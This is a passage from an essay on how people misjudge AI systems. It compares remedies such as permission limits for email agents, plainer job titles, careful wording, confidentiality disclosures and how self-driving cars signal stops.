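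Tighter limits make an agent less useful. An agent that waits all night for permission to send an email loses much of its advantage over a person who works in the daytime, and one that can only read a mailbox can't clear it. The principal has to weigh that loss against the harm the agent could do, and may reasonably let it draft replies without approval but require approval before it sends them.

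Dropping human job titles takes less effort, but probably reduces wrong expectations less. Judging by the org-chart experiment, a plainer title might help organisations that already list AI on their charts and make little difference elsewhere. The experiment with the companion and tool videos suggests that calling a system a tool could even increase trust.

Small changes in wording are an equally weak remedy. Freire and colleagues recommend writing that a system "processes" a question, not that it "understands" it. But they report an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which a system that called itself "I" seemed no more human overall than one that called itself "the system". A useful job description would tell people something they could act on, such as "drafts replies to clients, can't send them, and may lose instructions during long jobs", though marketing departments would probably not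 welcome it.

### Choosing a remedy

Which remedy works depends heavily on how much time people have. A driver with a second to react can't read a notice or recall a training course, so the most promising remedy is to change how the car moves, or at least how early it signals a stop. Someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot about a criminal investigation has time to read a sentence about confidentiality, and could lose a lot by not knowing what it says. That sentence would help them much more than a general reminder that the chatbot is a machine.

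To judge a particular system's abilities correctly, people need to know where it fails or have an easy way to find out. For agents, permissions are the safer choice when a mistake would be hard to reverse, because they still work if both the person and the agent get it wrong. But only the principal or the company can set them, so disclosure may be the only one of these protections that a client who receives the agent's email ever sees.

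Remedies can also work against each other. If a company marks its self-driving cars and then makes them drive more like people, other drivers who see the mark will expect a difference that is disappearing. A chatbot that sounds more like a caring friend may be easier to talk to, but the company then has to work harder to explain which of a friend's duties it doesn't accept.
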